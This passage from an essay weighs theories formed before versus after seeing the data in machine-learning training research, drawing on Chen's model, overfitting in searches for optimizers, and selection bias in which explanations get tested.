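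Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, takes nearly the opposite view. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) presents a model in which it is often best to look at the data before theorizing. In the model, researchers see only a noisy measurement of each idea's true quality. Suppose there are 100 ideas, and both quality and noise have a standard deviation of 1. A theorist who chooses without looking at the data gets an idea with an expected quality of 0. One who picks the idea with the best measurement can expect that measurement to be about 3.5 and the true quality to be about 1.8. The measurement greatly overstates the idea's quality, but the idea is still much better than one chosen without the data.

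Chen then lets theories differ in quality. Making theorists commit before they see the data weeds out bad theories, because a bad theory can't be fitted to the data afterwards. He calls this Darwinian learning. Looking at the data first helps theorists choose better ideas, which he calls statistical learning. In one version of the model, good theories rule out the worst 98% of ideas while bad ones rule out none, and theorizing after seeing the data makes published ideas 30% worse. If even good theories rule out less than about 75% of ideas, theorizing afterwards is better. Larger datasets also favor theorizing afterwards, because they contain more signal.

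The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen asks how to find good *ideas*, which in this field means training methods, and he is probably right about that, as Lion shows. But his model also implies that a larger share of published theories are good if theorists have to commit first. This comparison is the relevant one for the explanation question, and it supports Hitchcock and Sober's concern about late theories.

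Some features of training research support Chen's argument, which depends on testing a theory after it is proposed. Small experiments take little compute, so researchers can quickly run new tests of a late theory. Successful methods also spread to thousands of users, whose models and data the theorist never saw. Chen excludes theories that nobody could refute.

Other features of the field are reasons for suspicion. A theorist who wants to derive a known update rule can adjust many assumptions and has only one short formula to match. Theories of training also vary greatly in quality. Chen argues that committing in advance matters least in mature fields, where theories are about equally good, but this field isn't yet mature, since Muon alone has at least eight interpretations.

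Searches for new methods can overfit to the tasks used to score candidates. In Google's search for Lion, programs often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the team tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks before choosing. The method that scored best in GPT-4's search did worse than DPO on summaries. Researchers routinely hold out data to catch overfitting in a model or a method, but they rarely check a theory the same way, by building it on some methods and testing it on others.

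A late theory that has passed new tests of this kind deserves nearly as much confidence as an early one. Until it passes them, its agreement with the facts it was built on should count as only weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Which cases researchers study

Even perfect tests would distort our picture of the field if researchers applied them to unusual cases. Batch normalization, Wasserstein GANs and sharpness-aware minimization are famous partly because experiments contradicted their theories. An experiment that confirms what everyone already believes attracts less attention and may go unpublished.

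The distortion can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 techniques have a wrong explanation, and researchers publish tests of half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80. The literature then contains ten failures and four successes, so 71% of the explanations with published tests look wrong, when the true share among all 100 is 20%. Someone who used 71% as the starting probability that a new explanation is wrong would be far too pessimistic.

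There is also a bias in the other direction. Theorists mostly study methods that already work, so they seldom discover that their theory would justify a bad method equally well. They also run many of the tests of their own theories, as the Texas team did with Lion, and have reason to choose tests the theory will pass.

The best remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turn out. A researcher could run the same tests on every optimizer in a popular software library, or on every component of one published training recipe. This sample would include ordinary cases in which the theory is right, so it would give evaluators better starting odds and likelihood ratios than the famous cases can.
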